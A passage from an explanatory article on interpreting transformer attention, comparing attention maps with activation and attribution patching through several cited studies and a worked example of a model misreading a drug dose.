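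Their other mechanism let the model attend directly to a list of concepts. After training, the initial version gave each relevant concept about 2.5 times as much attention as each distractor, yet F1 was only 0.005 because a misplaced normalisation step had wrecked the model's internal representations. Anyone who checked only the attention would have thought the mechanism was working well.

A repaired version raised F1 from 0.188 to 0.221. When Duggal and colleagues trained and tested it with concepts from unrelated questions, F1 still reached 0.213, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on having the right concepts. The remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. A version with a better relevance signal showed a borderline benefit from the right concepts, but the benefit disappeared in a larger model.

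The generators were small and answered few questions correctly, so the study can't rule out a benefit in stronger models, but the lesson about controls holds either way. In the dose example, the clean prompt serves the same purpose as disabling the mechanism did in the study. The 50 mg sentence receives more attention than the 5 mg sentence in the failing run, but that would mean little if the same were true in the clean run.

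### Wording the report

In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) are careful not to overinterpret a large change in attention. Their model passes images and text through the same layers repeatedly. When the second cycle starts, the Gini coefficient of attention over the image jumps from 0.405 to 0.858, where 0 means attention is even and values close to 1 mean a few places receive nearly all of it. They call attention an "allocation diagnostic rather than a standalone causal explanation", and caution that concentrated attention doesn't by itself identify the parts of the image that matter causally. They add that their eight selected examples can't show how often such shifts occur. Their name for the jump, "Visual Aha Moment", undermines some of this care because it suggests a sudden insight, although they deny that the term has a psychological or causal meaning.

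Lin and colleagues call their attention shares "descriptive indicators", which fits what they measured. They also describe the effect of blacking out the camera image as an association rather than a strictly causal contribution, which is more cautious than necessary because they changed the image on purpose and measured the result. It remains unclear how much of the effect came from the missing content and how much from the strangeness of a black frame. They are less careful elsewhere, writing in a heading that latent reasoning "dominates" although they say in the introduction that the results don't identify a unique latent mechanism.

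Null results need the same care. Guo and colleagues write that their null result on the location of attention "does not establish equivalence", because their samples were too small to exclude a difference.

A report on the wrong dose could state that the typing error moved a fifth of one head's attention from the sentence with 5 mg to the sentence with 50 mg, a larger shift than 93 per cent of harmless errors caused. It would add that restoring the clean attention weights recovered 44 per cent of the lost margin, and give the results for the values and the matched control. It would also name the model and the head, give the number of new examples, and say that these tests don't explain why the attention weights changed.

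### Why measure attention if one can intervene?

A researcher who can patch a model could skip the attention maps, since they give only indirect evidence of a head's effect, which patching measures directly. Gandikota and colleagues found that patching heads chosen for their causal effect changed the answer more reliably than patching heads chosen for where they attended.

The main argument for using attention maps is that they require far fewer runs than patching every head. Patching each of 1,152 heads separately on 200 pairs takes about 230,000 runs, while recording every head's attention on the same pairs takes 400. If the maps narrow the search to 50 heads, patching those takes another 10,000 runs. However, this shortcut will miss a head whose values change while its attention weights stay the same.

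Attribution patching is another shortcut that uses gradients to estimate each patch's effect without running them all. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that it can miss saturated attention, where small changes in score hardly affect the weight. For example, raising the score of a token with a weight of 0.01 by 4.6 increases its weight to about 0.50, but an estimate from the initial slope would give only 0.056. Comparing the attention maps of the two runs would reveal the jump.

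Attention maps are more informative once patching has shown which heads matter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* used patching to find a head in Llama 3 that copies whichever answer option it attends to. The head's attention weights then show which option it is copying, without patching every new run. A hospital could use patching on a few hundred summaries to look for a head that copies doses, then monitor that head's attention in thousands more. It would have to repeat the search after changing models.
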